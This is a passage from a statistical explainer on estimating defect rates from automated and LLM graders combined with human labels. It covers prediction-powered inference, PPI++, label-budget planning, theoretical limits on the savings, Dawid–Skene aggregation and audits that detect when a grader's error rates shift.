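Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a more direct correction. The team runs A on all the changes and obtains human labels for a random sample. It then measures how far A's flag rate exceeds the true defect rate in the sample and subtracts that excess from A's overall flag rate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(a_j - y_j).$$

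Here $\tilde a_i$ is 1 if A flagged the $i$th of $N$ unlabelled changes, $a_j$ is 1 if A flagged the $j$th of $n$ labelled changes, and $y_j$ is 1 if the $j$th labelled change is defective. If A flagged 13.5% of the unlabelled changes and 14.2% of the labelled ones, and 5.4% of the labelled ones were defective, the estimated defect rate would be 13.5 − (14.2 − 5.4), or 4.7%.

The 95% interval is

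$$\hat\pi \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{a-y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{a}}{N}},$$

where the two $\hat\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of A's error and of A's verdict. The method assumes nothing about A's accuracy. It does require the labelled and unlabelled changes to come from the same source, and A must not have been trained on them.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that poor predictions can make this interval wider than the one from the labels alone. It adds a weight $\lambda$, chosen to make the variance as small as possible:

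$$\hat\pi_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar a_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar a_{\text{labelled}}).$$

The bars are averages. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores A, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With 1,000 reliable labels and 10,000 unlabelled changes judged by A, the best weight is about 0.26, and the methods compare as follows:

| Method | 95% margin around a prevalence of 5% |
|---|---|
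| Human labels alone | 1.35 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.87 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda$ = 1 | 2.05 points |
| PPI++, best $\lambda$ | 1.22 points |

Grader A wrongly flags so many changes that two of the three ways of using its verdicts are worse than ignoring them. Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the 1,000 labels only to estimate A's error rates and leaves out the most direct evidence in them, the number of the 1,000 changes that were defective.

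### How many human labels to buy

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* shows how a team can plan this kind of calculation in advance. A language model first rates all $N$ items, then people rate a random subset of $n$. Because the team controls how the subset is selected, it knows each item's chance of selection, so the estimate stays valid even if the model predicts human ratings badly.

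The plan starts with $n^*$, the number of human ratings that would be enough without the model. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the human ratings and the ratings predicted from the model, the design is equally precise when

$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{\rho^2}{N} + \frac{1-\rho^2}{n}.$$

If $n^*$ is 200 and $\rho^2$ is 0.7, a team with 2,000 model ratings needs 65 human ratings. If it has 100 human ratings, 400 model ratings are enough. No number of model ratings can reduce the number of human ratings needed below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. For A, $\rho^2$ is 0.2, so its ratings can replace at most a fifth of the human ratings.

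The model may also predict human ratings better for some kinds of item than others. In one example, $\rho^2$ is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The cheapest design that matches the precision of 200 human ratings uses 33 human ratings on the first half and 61 on the second. The gain over sampling both halves equally is usually modest. It is 12.9% when $\rho^2$ is 0.8 for one half and 0.1 for the other, but barely exceeds 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. The plan also relies on a pilot study to estimate $\rho^2$, and if that estimate is too high, the team will collect too few human ratings.

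Choi and colleagues compare the Rogan–Gladen method with a simple random audit. If automated verdicts are free, the number of labels a random audit needs, divided by the number Rogan–Gladen needs for the same precision, is

$$\eta = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(c-f)^2}{\left[(1-\pi)\sqrt{f(1-f)}+\pi\sqrt{c(1-c)}\right]^2}.$$

A's ratio is 0.25, so using A this way would take four times as many human labels as ignoring it. Even a program with H's error rates would have a ratio of 0.70. The ratios would be higher if defects were more common. If half the changes were defective, A's ratio would be 1, meaning that using A would take as many human labels as ignoring it, and the program with H's error rates would have a ratio of 2.7.

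When automated verdicts cost $C_A$ each, Rogan–Gladen is cheaper only if a human label costs more than

$$\frac{C_A\,q(1-q)}{(c-f)^2\,\pi(1-\pi)\left(1-1/\sqrt{\eta}\right)^2},$$

and only if $\eta$ is above 1. If half the changes were defective, the program with H's error rates and A's price of $0.02 would be worth using once a human label cost more than about 18 cents. If $\eta$ is 1 or less, human labels can't be expensive enough to justify the method.

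Choi and colleagues tested how often real models meet the condition by having eight models judge each other's answers. On MMLU-Pro, the ratio $\eta$ was above 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs. It was highest, at 1.45, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which gave a break-even label price of about $0.09. For the other five pairs, the price ranged from $0.34 to $21.55. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pair met the condition. Even an accurate judge could fail the condition if it accepted too many wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its ratio was 0.25, the same as A's.

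These figures overstate the automated judges' value in one respect, because the formula assumes that the team can get the ideal mix of right and wrong examples without paying to find them. They understate it in another, because they cover only Rogan–Gladen, and the table above shows that PPI++ gets some value from A where Rogan–Gladen gets none.

### A limit on the savings

PPI++ is close to the best any method can do. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider estimates that are right on average and come from randomly sampled labels and pass-or-flag verdicts. They prove that automated verdicts can make each human label worth at most

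$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. They also prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. In that case, automated verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels.

In the example, the coding model is right on 95% of changes and A on 89.5%, so the limit applies to A. It would also apply to H, which is right on 94.75%, if the team used H's verdicts as a cheaper substitute for perfect labels. A cuts the number of labels needed by about 20%, and H would cut it by 41%. A grader that caught all 500 defects but falsely flagged 500 sound changes would be right as often as the coding model and would cut the number by 47%, which is close to the limit.

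A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any saving in labels. A program that flagged 5% of changes at random, the same as the true defect rate, would match the truth on 90.5% of them, more often than A does. But its verdicts would have no correlation with the truth, so they couldn't replace any labels.

The limit of two doesn't hold when judging is much easier than the task, such as when a program can test an answer that was hard to find. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles to four. Sampling some groups more heavily can also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely raised the gain above two for the strongest models. Letting the judge report probabilities improved the results but did not remove the limit when the judge was the weaker model. In their experiments on MMLU with pass-or-flag verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when the best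 models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

When several graders judge the same items, a team can estimate their error rates without knowing the truth about any of them. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It assumes that each item is really sound or defective and that the graders err independently. The algorithm works as follows:

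1. Give each item a provisional probability $w$ of being defective, for example 1 if most graders flagged it and 0 otherwise.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were labels. The prevalence $\pi$ is the average of $w$. Each grader's catch rate is the share of the total $w$ that lies on items the grader flagged, and the false-flag rate is the same share calculated with $1-w$.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate $w$ for each item from the new rates.
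4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

If $v_i$ is 1 when grader $i$ flagged the item and 0 when it passed it, the third step is

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_i \left(\frac{c_i}{f_i}\right)^{v_i}\left(\frac{1-c_i}{1-f_i}\right)^{1-v_i}.$$

Suppose three independent graders with A's error rates judge the 10,000 changes. At least two of them flag 714 changes, so the first round starts with estimates of 7.1% for prevalence, 79% for catch rates and 8.5% for false-flag rates. Bayes' rule then gives changes with exactly two flags a 61% chance of being defective, and the estimated number of defects falls to 625. Further rounds move the estimates towards the true values of 500 defects, 80% catch rates and 10% false-flag rates.

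The method needs at least three graders. Two graders, such as A and H, produce only four combinations of verdicts, which is too little information to determine both graders' error rates and the prevalence. Three graders provide just enough information for these estimates, and a fourth makes it possible to test whether the graders err independently.

When graders make the same errors, the estimates can be badly wrong with no sign of a problem. If the three graders were copies of A that made identical mistakes, they would all flag the same 1,350 changes. The algorithm would then estimate 1,350 defects, with a 100% catch rate and no false flags for each grader.

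Adding one good independent grader doesn't solve the problem. With two copies of A and one H, the best fit treats A's verdict as the truth, because the copies never disagree. H, who catches 90% of defects, would appear to catch 30%. Using several language models causes a milder version of this problem, because the models' errors overlap. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* tries to model the overlap directly. A simpler precaution is to audit a random sample of changes and fix $w$ at 0 or 1 for each, so that the estimates have to fit some known answers.

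### When to measure again

Error rates are specific to a grader and the kind of work it judges. If the team replaces grader A, it can measure the new grader's error rates on the changes it has already labelled, but if it replaces the coding model, those changes may no longer be representative of the work being graded.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly reused error rates can mislead. Two automated graders marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. The next table shows each grader's $J$, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, on each model's answers. It also gives Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, as estimated by Rogan–Gladen with one set of error rates for both models and by PPI++ with labels for each model:

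| Subject and grader | $J$ on Gemma's answers | $J$ on Qwen's answers | True lead | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but Rogan–Gladen estimates put it far behind, with 95% intervals for the difference that excluded zero. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead. The graders' $J$ also differed greatly between subjects, so error rates measured on one task may not hold for another.

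Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and reusing error rates only if the values are close. That requires labels for every model, which is much of the work that reuse was meant to avoid. In maths, the two models had similar values of $J$, but comparing them still gave a misleading result because they were almost equally accurate.

The same thing could happen in code review. Suppose a new coding model still makes 500 defective changes in 10,000, but they are subtler and A catches only 60% of them. The number of defects that A misses doubles from 100 to 200, while its flag rate falls from 13.5% to 12.5%. With the old error rates, Rogan–Gladen would put prevalence at 3.6%, and the team would wrongly think the new model was an improvement.

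A change in prevalence alone doesn't necessarily alter a program's catch and false-flag rates, but it changes the share of its flags that are right, its agreement with people and its kappa. Prevalence may also affect how carefully people look, as the mammography studies showed, so the team may have to measure H again even when A's rates haven't changed.

A continuing random audit of A's passes can reveal a shift that doesn't show in the flag rate. With 1,000 audited changes, the team would expect to find about 12 defects under the old model and 23 under the new one. If it investigated whenever it found 18 or more, it would detect the doubling nearly nine times in ten and raise a false alarm about one time in 20. At $10 a label, each audit would cost $10,000. Auditing 100 changes would cost only $1,000, but the team would expect to find about one defect under the old model and two under the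 new one, a difference too small to notice.
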